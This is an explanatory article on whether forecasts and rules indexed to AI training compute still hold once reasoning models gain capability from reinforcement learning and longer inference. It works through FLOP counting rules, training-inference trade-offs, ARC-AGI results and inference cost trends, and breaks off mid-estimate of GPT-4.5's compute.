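# Reasoning models and the resolution of AI forecasts indexed to training compute

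## What forecasts indexed to training compute claim

A forecast indexed to training compute ties an AI capability, or the date of its arrival, to the amount of computation developers use to train a model. The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Forecasters have used these predictions to estimate when AI might match human experts, and governments in the European Union and the United States have written FLOP figures into rules. Both uses depend on the assumption that a model's abilities come mostly from the size of its training run. Reasoning models, the first of which was OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, weakened that assumption because much of their gain comes from a different kind of training and from longer computation when the model is used. So whether an older forecast came true can now depend on which operations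 one counts.

### Counting operations

A model's FLOP figure is a total, whereas chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second. The totals are so large that forecasters compare them by orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten.

A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, usually the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Post-training covers all later stages, including reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times and the training procedure adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained by RL to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. RL made longer reasoning more useful.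 Earlier models such as the original GPT-4 gained little from instructions to think for longer, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of AI models.

Most of the counting rests on two approximations from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Passing one token through a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N per token, and for a training set of D tokens:

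- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token the model processes

For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a training compute of 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 5.63 × 10^23, based on a slightly lower token count. Running Chinchilla takes about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so even a 100,000-token chain of reasoning would take only 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, about one forty-millionth of the training total. Total inference compute equals training compute only once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

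The approximations need some care with newer systems. Many models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on any given token, and for these N means the number of active parameters. Kaplan and colleagues also left out computation that grows with the length of the text being processed. The omission hardly matters at the 1,024 tokens they used, but by their formula the missing term is as large as 2N once the number of tokens reaches twelve times the model's internal width, a length that long chains of reasoning can reach.

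RL training includes inference, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) therefore counts 2N for every token the model generates during RL and 6N for every token used in an update. Anyone who excludes "inference" from a compute count has to specify whether they mean only customers' use of the model or also the attempts it generates during training.

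### Why forecasters chose training compute

Early forecasts in this tradition relied on computer speed. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared computers' operations per second with the human brain's; in 1988 Moravec expected human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Biological Anchors* report instead estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system.

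By then there was an empirical reason to prefer training compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls as a power law in training compute. When the model size is chosen well for the budget, the loss is proportional to C^(−0.050), where C is the compute, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, an unusually wide range for machine learning, which made it natural to extrapolate them.

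The regularity assumes that developers use the compute well, so a FLOP figure never determined capability by itself, even before reasoning models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* showed that many developers had not used it well. It calculated that DeepMind's earlier model Gopher should have been a quarter of the size and trained on four times as many tokens for the same compute. Gopher took 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla, the model trained to test the calculation, took nearly the same number and was clearly better. The resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, is still in use, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget.

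Training compute was also a practical measure because outsiders can estimate it, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes. If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data, they can multiply them as above. If not, they can work from the hardware and training time. For example, OpenAI reported that a version of its ImageGPT model took about 2,500 days of computing on a V100 chip. Assuming the chip ran at 30% of its peak speed, the estimate is 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. When both kinds of information are missing, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known.

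Epoch AI's 90% intervals for training compute extend a factor of 3 in either direction for estimates it labels confident, 10 for likely ones and 31 for speculative ones, such as its estimate for GPT-4. Estimating compute from benchmark scores requires assuming the relation between compute and capability that a forecast is about, so these estimates are also poorly suited to judging the forecast. Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude them from studies of that relation.

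None of this mattered much while pretraining dominated. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written jointly with policy writers at Google DeepMind, puts pretraining at 90–99% of total training compute when the EU AI Act was being drafted. A forecaster who didn't specify which stages "training compute" covered was leaving out at most a tenth of the total.

### Three forms of claim

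Forecasts that connect a capability K to an amount of training compute C take three forms, and different evidence refutes each.

"C FLOP will be enough for K" states a sufficient condition. Refuting it requires a competent training run that uses C FLOP and fails to produce K. Until someone does a run of that size, the claim is untested, even if a developer reaches K with less training compute. Reaching K that way may make the claim uninteresting, but not false.

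"K needs C FLOP" means that C is necessary for K, so a single model that achieves K with less compute proves the claim wrong. A training run above C that fails to produce K does not, because the forecaster never claimed that C would be sufficient. The two claims are easy to confuse in phrases like "the compute required for AGI", where "required" can mean either necessary or sufficient. A forecaster who names a single figure as the point at which K will appear has usually made both claims.

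A rate claim has the form "each tenfold increase in compute produces this much improvement". Testing one requires a series of models that differ in little besides compute. Kaplan and colleagues' finding about loss is the standard example, but loss is not the same as capability, and the evidence on capability is less consistent. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares pretrained models with the level that the best post-trained models reach at a given amount of compute. That level rises consistently with compute, but the accuracy of the pretrained models often does not, and some larger runs score below smaller ones. A rate claim is therefore better supported when it is about the best result attainable with a given amount of compute than when it is about whichever model a company happens to release.

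According to Epoch AI, RL raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, from about 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. RL used a fifth as much compute as pretraining had, so it increased total FLOP by less than a tenth of an order of magnitude. No plausible rate of improvement fitted to pretraining would predict such a large jump from so little extra compute. A forecaster who claimed a rate "other things being equal" can fairly reply that the training method had changed, but that defense is not available to one who held that total compute alone determines performance.

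Forecasts of dates add a second claim, about when someone will train a model with C. Such a forecast can be wrong because the capability needed a different amount of compute or because training compute grew at a different pace. It can also get the year right because these two errors cancel. Many forecasters give probabilities over a range of C instead of one figure. A single model with the capability seldom refutes such a forecast outright, but it is strong evidence against one that gave the model's level of compute a 2% chance of being enough.

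### Four counting rules

A counting rule fixes which operations go into the total. Four are in common use.

*Pretraining only* counts the stage that the scaling laws described. It is the narrowest rule and leaves out all RL.

*The whole final training run* includes both pre-training and post-training. Epoch AI usually means this by "training compute". It adds the two stages without weighting them, and leaves out experiments and related work such as generating synthetic data. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* warns that including experiments could reverse the order of two models ranked by compute.

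*Effective compute* is physical training FLOP multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If developers now need only a third of the FLOP they needed in the base year to reach the same performance, a run today counts triple. Similarly, a single technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to bring the same benefit. The multiplier is hard to estimate independently of the capability being forecast. If someone derives it from that capability, no result could count against the forecast.

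*Training plus inference* adds the compute used to run the model to the compute used to train it. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) minimizes such a total to find the most efficient way to build a model that will serve a known amount of demand over its lifetime. The rule suits that purpose, but that doesn't make it a good index of capability.

The choice matters a great deal. Suppose a forecaster wrote some years ago that 10^24 FLOP would be both necessary and sufficient to pass a certain exam, and that two models have since appeared.

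Model A has 50 billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, which took 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP. It had no RL training, and it fails the exam. Algorithms had become three times as efficient by its release, and it has since processed 10 trillion tokens for customers.

Model B is smaller, with 20 billion parameters. Its developer pretrained it on 6 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. In RL it then generated 2.5 trillion tokens and learned from all of them, which added 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP at 8N FLOP per token. Model B passes, and efficiency had risen tenfold by then. Customers have so far run 2 trillion tokens through it.

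| Counting rule | Model A (fails) | Model B (passes) | "Needs 10^24" | "10^24 is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6.0 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 | refuted | untested |
| Whole final training run | 6.0 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 | stands | right in one case |
| Effective compute | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | stands | refuted |
| Training plus inference | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | stands | refuted |

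The facts are the same in every row. Under the pretraining rule, the forecaster was wrong about what passing the exam requires, but the forecast looks excellent if the whole training run counts. Using effective compute preserves the claim that reaching the threshold is necessary to pass, but undermines the claim that it is sufficient, because Model A is now above the threshold and still fails.

The last row gives the oddest result. Model A was below 10^24 FLOP when it was released and crossed that line because customers kept using it, though its parameters and exam result did not change. One could instead add only the inference spent on the exam. But if Model B used 100,000 tokens, that adds 4 × 10^15 FLOP, which is negligible in a total of 10^24, so the verdicts are the same as for the whole final run. Neither total reflects what longer thinking contributes to the score.

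Real cases are worse because the inputs are uncertain. If Model B's total were one of Epoch AI's confident estimates, the interval would run from about 3.7 × 10^23 to 3.4 × 10^24, with the 10^24 line well inside it.

### Fixing the rule in advance

In every case, the forecast's own text determines how training compute is counted. A rule adopted after the event cannot confirm the forecast, even if it would be a sensible basis for the next one. Likewise, critics cannot refute a forecast about the whole training run by counting only pretraining compute.

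Forecasts often don't say what counts as training compute, so the term has to be read as it was ordinarily used at the time. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines it as the number of FLOP required to train the final version of a system, which suggests counting the whole final run. If a forecast can reasonably be read as using either of two counting rules, and they lead to different verdicts, the forecast is undecided.

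Philip Tetlock's *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002) gives good reason to be strict about this. Tetlock, a psychologist, followed experts on world politics as events appeared to confirm or contradict their conditional forecasts. Experts whose forecasts had missed tended to defend them, for example by arguing that the conditions had never been met, and so stayed confident in the views behind the forecasts. This tendency was stronger among those who preferred simple theories and settled explanations.

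Tetlock also asked whether such defences were rational, and some are. If a forecaster wrote that 10^26 FLOP would be enough for a capability, and nobody has used that much, the forecaster can fairly reply that the condition hasn't been met. That defence isn't available to a forecaster who wrote that the capability needs 10^26 FLOP. Once a model has achieved it with less, the forecaster can defend the claim only by counting the operations differently.

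## OpenAI's o1 and o3: buying capability with inference compute

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and showed the first results from its successor, o3, that December. Both scored far above GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous general-purpose model, on tests of mathematics and science. Epoch AI judges that the extra training most likely added less than 20% to the base model's training compute. Much of the improvement came from using more compute at inference.

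Whether forecasts indexed to training compute still hold depends partly on how much training compute a given amount of inference compute can replace. Researchers have tried to measure that on board games, programming problems and science questions.

### Why more tokens raise the score

A trained model with N parameters does roughly the same arithmetic for every token, about 2N FLOP, however hard the question is. If it has to answer immediately, it must do all of its reasoning while computing the first few tokens. If it writes out intermediate steps, it can use the result of each step as input to the next. This lets the model carry out many more steps in sequence with the same parameters. It can also check a result and try another approach if the check fails.

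Another way to spend inference compute is to make many separate attempts. If a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, for 50 times the compute. This is only useful if something can pick out the right answer. Automatic tests can do that for a computer program, but for most questions the system has to choose the most common answer or rely on another model's judgment. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) illustrates the importance of selection with AlphaCode, a program-writing system from DeepMind. AlphaCode's score kept rising with more samples when any correct program among them counted as a success, but levelled off when it could submit only ten of them.

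RL changes how the model uses the extra tokens by making useful behaviors more common, such as splitting up a problem or rechecking a doubtful step. This can raise the score at a given length of reasoning and increase how long the model can reason before further tokens stop helping.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart of the model's accuracy on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), reproduces the chart. One panel shows accuracy rising with RL compute, and the other shows it rising with inference compute. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the second panel shows o1's accuracy rising from around 20% to around 80% with 100 times more inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, so outsiders could see the ratios between compute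 levels but not the absolute amounts.

Both panels have a logarithmic compute axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, another essay by Ord, warns that a straight line on such a chart looks more impressive than it is. On Epoch AI's reading, o1 gained about 30 points for each tenfold increase in inference compute, so the second 30 points took ten times as much additional compute as the first.

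### o3 on ARC-AGI

The most extreme early example came from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that people find easy and language models found very hard. The best scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, the organization behind the test ran an early version of o3, now called o3-preview, on 100 private puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the model scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which used about 172 times as much compute.

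OpenAI used the extra compute for more attempts at each puzzle rather than longer reasoning in each attempt. The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens for six attempts at each of 100 puzzles, or about 56,000 tokens per attempt. The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens, also about 56,000 per attempt. The system then chose among the attempts by a method that ARC Prize could only guess at. The score rose 11.8 points for 2.2 orders of magnitude more compute, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. At the prices ARC Prize later assumed, the cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560, compared with roughly $5 to pay a person to solve one.

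Ord points out that o3-preview used about 10,000 times as much compute in this demonstration as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, and that o3-preview's performance had not plateaued. The factor of 10,000 shows how widely OpenAI was now varying inference compute. It is weaker evidence of how much inference compute improves performance, because o1-mini and o3-preview were different models, and OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the test's public training puzzles. Only the factor of 172 compares the same model at two levels of inference compute.

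ARC Prize set 85% as the score required for its grand prize, which also had conditions on cost and openness. o3-preview scored below 85% with six attempts and above it with 1,024, using the same parameters and therefore the same training compute. A claim that some amount of training compute "is enough for 85% on ARC-AGI-1" is therefore incomplete unless the forecaster also states an inference budget.

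The version of o3 released to customers in April 2025 was a different model with less inference compute available to it. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because the puzzles it answered tended to be the easier ones. On puzzles it solved at both medium and high, it used more tokens at high to reach the same answer.

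ARC Prize also found that wrong answers tended to take more tokens than right ones. Hard puzzles lead to both longer chains of reasoning and a higher risk of failure, so this does not show that longer reasoning made the answers worse. To measure the value of inference compute, researchers have to vary it on a fixed set of questions rather than compare a model's long answers with its short ones.

### What a tenfold saving in training costs

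Jones (2021) made a clean measurement of this kind before reasoning models existed. He used AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a neural network suggests moves and a search program looks ahead, calling the network for each position it examines. He applied it to Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones could vary the network's training and the size of the search independently. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute needed during play by a factor of about 15, until the search examined only one position.

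The two kinds of compute can replace each other here because a better network judges positions more accurately, so the program can look at fewer continuations. A deeper search, in turn, catches some of the mistakes a weaker network makes about individual positions.

The rate varies even within Hex. When Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the analysis, they found that weak agents needed somewhat more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of inference compute to replace one of training compute. Close to perfect play, 1.1 orders of magnitude of inference compute replaced 1.6 of training compute, because larger networks alone could not reach perfect play.

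For language models, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated three rates, which depend on the task:

- For most language tasks, 1–2 orders of magnitude more compute per inference would save about one order of magnitude of training.
- For tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts, 2–3 would save about two.
- For tasks with cheap checking and cheap failure, such as writing code against automatic tests, 5–6 would save three to four.

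The last rate is the least certain, because it extrapolates AlphaCode's results over twice the range of the data, and on an easier mathematics test extra samples eventually stopped helping. All three rates also hold only within a limited span. Beyond it, increasing only training compute or only inference compute brings diminishing returns, so the curve of combinations that give equal performance is L-shaped. Epoch AI later wrote that the span is often a few orders of magnitude.

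People often apply the first rate to reasoning models, but Villalobos and Atkinson published it more than a year before o1. They discussed chain of thought but didn't estimate a rate for it, partly because they had too little data and partly because developers at the time couldn't vary how intensively they used it. The rate therefore leaves out the main method that o1 uses. Their forecast about what companies would sell has held up better. They expected companies to sell versions that are cheap to run, and not to offer more capable versions that use more inference at scale. The gap between o3-preview and the o3 that went on sale fits that forecast.

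### The compute-equivalent gain of reasoning models

Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning models over older models. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores within one company's family of models. It then used the curve to find the pretraining compute that corresponds to a reasoning model's score, and divided that amount by the compute of the ordinary model the reasoning model came from.

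Suppose that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute multiplies a model's odds of answering correctly by 2.7, and that an ordinary model scores 50% (odds of 1 to 1). If its reasoning version scores 73% (2.7 to 1), the gain is equivalent to 10 times as much pretraining compute. If it scores 88% (about 7.3 to 1), the gain is equivalent to 100 times as much. The estimate is less reliable near the top of the scale, where a small change in score has a larger effect. Moving from 97% to 98% multiplies the estimated gain by about 2.6, compared with about 1.1 for moving from 50% to 51%.

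Epoch AI estimated o1's gain over GPT-4o at about 9 on GPQA diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Its central estimate across three science and mathematics benchmarks was about 10, with individual results between 1 and 100. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were similar, assuming it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Epoch AI considers the estimates highly uncertain. Outsiders have to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, few models have both public scores and compute estimates, and other algorithmic improvements also affect the fitted curve.

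The gain also depends on the task. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection. Epoch AI saw little improvement on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. Scores on most benchmarks did improve, but benchmarks tend to use questions with answers that are easy to check, and RL works best on those questions.

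A forecaster who includes a tenfold gain in an effective-compute total should also note the extra inference it required. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated 2–3 times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off, and turning it on multiplied the output by another 10–20. A tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have improved the model without requiring those extra tokens.

### A measurement from 2026, and its arithmetic

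*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses far more data from reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed compute limits. He combined benchmark results from Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, then grouped the results into bands by training compute and by number of tokens used. He averaged the ten best scores for each combination of bands and compared how many tokens each training compute band needed to reach 70% on GPQA diamond.

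Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but his figures differ by a factor of 14.4, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude. For a difference of 1.4, the second figure would have to be about 2.8 million tokens. He may have turned a factor of 14 into an exponent of 1.4, but his text doesn't show how the error arose.

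The corrected figure is less precise than its decimal places imply. Each band covers half an order of magnitude, so two models from bands nominally a factor of 10 apart can differ in training compute by a factor of about 3 to 30. The training figures for most closed models are also estimates. The bands mix models from different dates, and Ruiloba Portilla shows elsewhere that later models score higher with the same number of tokens. The comparison therefore understates the disadvantage of using less training compute if the models in the lower band are mostly newer, and overstates it if they are mostly older.

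Tokens are also the wrong unit for a comparison with Villalobos and Atkinson, who measured compute. A smaller model's tokens are cheaper, as Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* notes. Suppose both models follow the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. Training compute is then 6 × N × 20N = 120N², which means that N grows as the square root of compute. The 10^25 FLOP model has about 289 billion parameters and the 10^24 model about 91 billion, so the smaller model's tokens cost about 3.2 times less. To reach 70%, the two models use:

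- larger model: 111,300 tokens × 5.77 × 10^11 FLOP per token ≈ 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP
- smaller model: 1,600,000 tokens × 1.83 × 10^11 FLOP per token ≈ 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP

The smaller model uses 14 times as many tokens but only about 4.5 times as much compute, an increase of 0.66 orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla says his result agrees with Villalobos and Atkinson's range of 1–2 orders of magnitude. For these model sizes, his result in FLOP is below that range, so the extra inference compute needed would be less than they estimated.

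Few recent models follow the 20-token rule, though. Developers now train smaller models on more data, and many use mixtures of experts. For example, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, but it uses 5.1 billion parameters per token against the smaller model's 3.6 billion, so it needs only 1.4 times as much compute per token. At that ratio, a smaller model that generated 14 times as many tokens as a larger one would use about 10 times as much compute. The extra compute needed to process long texts would raise that further.

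| Measurement | Task | Unit | Inference that replaces a tenfold increase in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | compute | 15 times (1.2 OOM) |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | most language tasks | compute | 10–100 times (1–2 OOM) |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | GPQA diamond | tokens | 25 times (1.4 OOM) |
| Ruiloba Portilla, recalculated | GPQA diamond | tokens | 14 times (1.16 OOM) |
| The same, with N growing as √C | GPQA diamond | compute | 4.5 times (0.66 OOM) |
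| The same, with gpt-oss token costs | GPQA diamond | compute | 10 times (1.0 OOM) |

At any of these rates, a small amount of inference can replace a great deal of training if the user has only a few questions. In the worked example, the smaller model saves 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training and uses about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP more each time it runs the benchmark, so it would take about 40 million runs to use up the saving. A company with millions of customers can reach that volume, but a research team that needs a capability once will not. A capability is therefore likely to appear first at a lower training compute than the level at which it becomes economical to sell, and one such appearance would refute a forecast that the capability needs more training compute.

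### Where more thinking stops helping

The two gpt-oss models can also be compared without the problem of different release dates, since OpenAI released them together. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every token budget. The benefit of extra tokens varied a great deal by task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much per additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests the use of tools in conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more. Each gain-per-token figure comes from only two points, one at low effort and one at high, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

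The larger model tended to do better on the harder benchmarks. If that holds more widely, then on the tasks that forecasts of advanced AI are about, long reasoning is a poor substitute for training. Villalobos and Atkinson had expected inference compute to substitute comparatively well for training compute on problems that need sequential reasoning, which are often hard. The comparison covers only two models from one company, so it can't settle the disagreement.

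Ruiloba Portilla's larger data set shows diminishing returns in every half-year period he examined. The number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time, so newer models could make use of longer reasoning. However, he saw no consistent change in the gain per token. He concludes that there is probably an upper limit to what inference can add for a given amount of training compute.

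The evidence for a firm limit is weaker than that. His curves join the best scores of different models at different token counts, and a model that uses very many tokens may just be inefficient. They also leave out repeated sampling, as he acknowledges, and o3-preview was still gaining from it at 1,024 attempts. His results do show that public models don't yet improve indefinitely when they write longer answers.

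Ord proposes a rule of thumb for comparing pretraining and inference scaling, in which effective orders of magnitude equal those of pretraining plus 0.7 times those of inference. The 0.7 falls within the range of 0.5 to 1 that he takes from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, but he cautions against relying on it too heavily because the benefit of inference scaling depends on the task. He bases a warning about legal compute thresholds on this rule.

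The rule fits ARC-AGI-1 badly. By the formula, o3-preview's 172-fold increase in inference compute was equivalent to 1.6 orders of magnitude more pretraining compute, but all the scaling from GPT-3 to GPT-4o had raised the score by only 5 points. ARC Prize argued at the time that no amount of additional compute would have brought GPT-4 to o3's level, though nobody has tested this. If ARC Prize is right, inference compute on this benchmark can't be converted into an equivalent amount of pretraining compute until a model has had some reasoning training.

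### How much of the gain came from RL

Epoch AI also tried to divide the improvement in Claude 3.7 Sonnet between reasoning training and longer thinking, and found that they contributed roughly equally to the compute-equivalent gain. It measured the effect of training as the difference between the older model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off. But the new model wrote longer answers even in that mode, so some of the difference was due to inference.

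In October 2025 Ord corrected for this using the same data. He drew the line relating Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to the number of tokens it wrote, then read off the score it would have had with only as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The difference between that score and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the part of the improvement due to RL at equal length, and the rest comes from writing more tokens.

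| Benchmark | Points from RL at equal length | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, a set of high-school competition problems, the 28-point gain required chains of reasoning about 30 times as long. Ord concludes that most of the benefit of RL reaches users only if someone pays for the extra tokens on every question.

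Ord's division is useful for showing who pays and when, but less convincing as an account of causes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would probably have gained much less from 30 times as many tokens, since it had not learned to use them. The 28 points needed both the training and the tokens, so Ord could just as fairly have described them as a gain from RL that requires more inference. The result also comes from one pair of models and assumes that only RL changed between them.

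In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that RL compute must grow 10,000 times to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute. In OpenAI's o1 chart, 100 times more RL compute raised accuracy from around 33% to around 66%, about half the improvement from 100 times more inference compute. At half the slope, an equal gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude. Epoch AI replies that the slopes come from a handful of points on a chart without numbers, and that they can change with the algorithm. In one set of smaller experiments, a better RL method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. Ord's estimate describes OpenAI's early reasoning models at best, and later RL methods have probably made it out of date.

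A more basic reply to Ord is that developers can use the results of inference for training. They can run a model at great length on difficult problems, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model on them. The new model then reaches some of the same answers with fewer tokens. Ord himself describes this loop, using AlphaGo Zero as an example. DeepMind had the network play 25,000 games of Go against itself with the help of a long search, trained it to predict the moves the search chose, and repeated the process with the improved network.

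AlphaGo Zero shows that the loop can work very well in Go, where the rules determine who won. The evidence for language models is less direct. Ruiloba Portilla finds that inference is getting cheaper and models smaller, which would make the loop affordable, but public data don't show how much companies use it. If they use it heavily, much of a model's ability could come from inference that is included neither in Epoch AI's count of its training compute nor in what its users pay.

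### One model, two scores

All the exchange rates assume that a score depends on training, inference and the task. Results from 2026 show that it also depends on the harness, the software that passes information between a model and a test. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar games whose rules they have to work out by playing. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

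ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The Provider Adapter run scored higher and cost less, at $19,000 against $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, in the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

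An exchange rate between training and inference cannot describe this improvement, because training stayed the same and inference fell. The effect is not unique to Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar one with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, after the company retained the model's reasoning and turned on a setting that condenses long conversations.

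The relevant score depends on the forecast. If someone predicted that a certain amount of training compute would be enough to solve ARC-AGI-3, the 99.9% counts, because the model solved it using a general method for managing memory. If someone predicted a rate of improvement between models, both models have to be tested with the same harness. TNW gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and acknowledges that its earlier coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8%. That mistake overstated the improvement between the two models by 37 points.

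### Whether the cost of inference lasts

A capability can become much cheaper soon after it first appears. Epoch AI gives the example of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that score at high effort. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low effort. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about 3 over eight months, equivalent to about 5 over a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the general trend is for costs to fall by a factor of 5–10 a year.

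Inference prices are falling partly because smaller models can learn from the reasoning of larger ones, developers train models to reason more concisely, and new chips lower the price of each operation. The chips lower the price without reducing the FLOP used, so prices fall more than FLOP does, and a forecaster can't simply use the price trend to adjust an inference budget stated in FLOP.

Other estimates show a much faster decline. Ruiloba Portilla calculates that the cost of running a collection of benchmarks at a fixed score falls by a median factor of 73 a year. His weighted average is a factor of 32,000, but it drops to 27 when he removes a single score level that o1's very high price distorts. Numbers that change this much with the method are weak support for any particular rate. Epoch AI's lower range is safer to use, but Epoch AI warns that even this range may partly reflect how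 unusually well small models trained to imitate larger ones do on benchmarks. Such models seem more brittle in other uses, and there may be a size below which no amount of imitation produces a capable general agent.

If prices fall by a factor of 5–10 a year, a capability that initially needs 172 times the ordinary spending on inference would reach the ordinary price in roughly two to three years. A forecast of the year a capability arrives can therefore be right about its first demonstration and wrong about its general use, or the reverse, even if it is right about training compute.

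## GPT-5: a stronger model trained with less compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on coding, search and many other tasks, but Epoch AI judges that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it. Before GPT-5, OpenAI had used around 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model than for the previous one.

Epoch AI's median estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a twentieth of what the earlier trend implied. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives 10^27 FLOP as the pretraining compute that would have kept GPT-5 on that trend. A commenter on the prediction market *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* also predicted about 10^27, starting from Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3 and assuming that frontier compute doubles every five months.

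### How much compute each model took

OpenAI has not published a FLOP figure for either model, so outsiders have to estimate both. For GPT-4.5 they can work from the hardware. Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 90 to 165 days for a large OpenAI run in 2024, apparently the one that produced GPT-4.5. An H100 can do about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, and large training runs typically achieve 30–40% of the peak. At 40%, the inputs give:

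- low: 40,000 chips × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP
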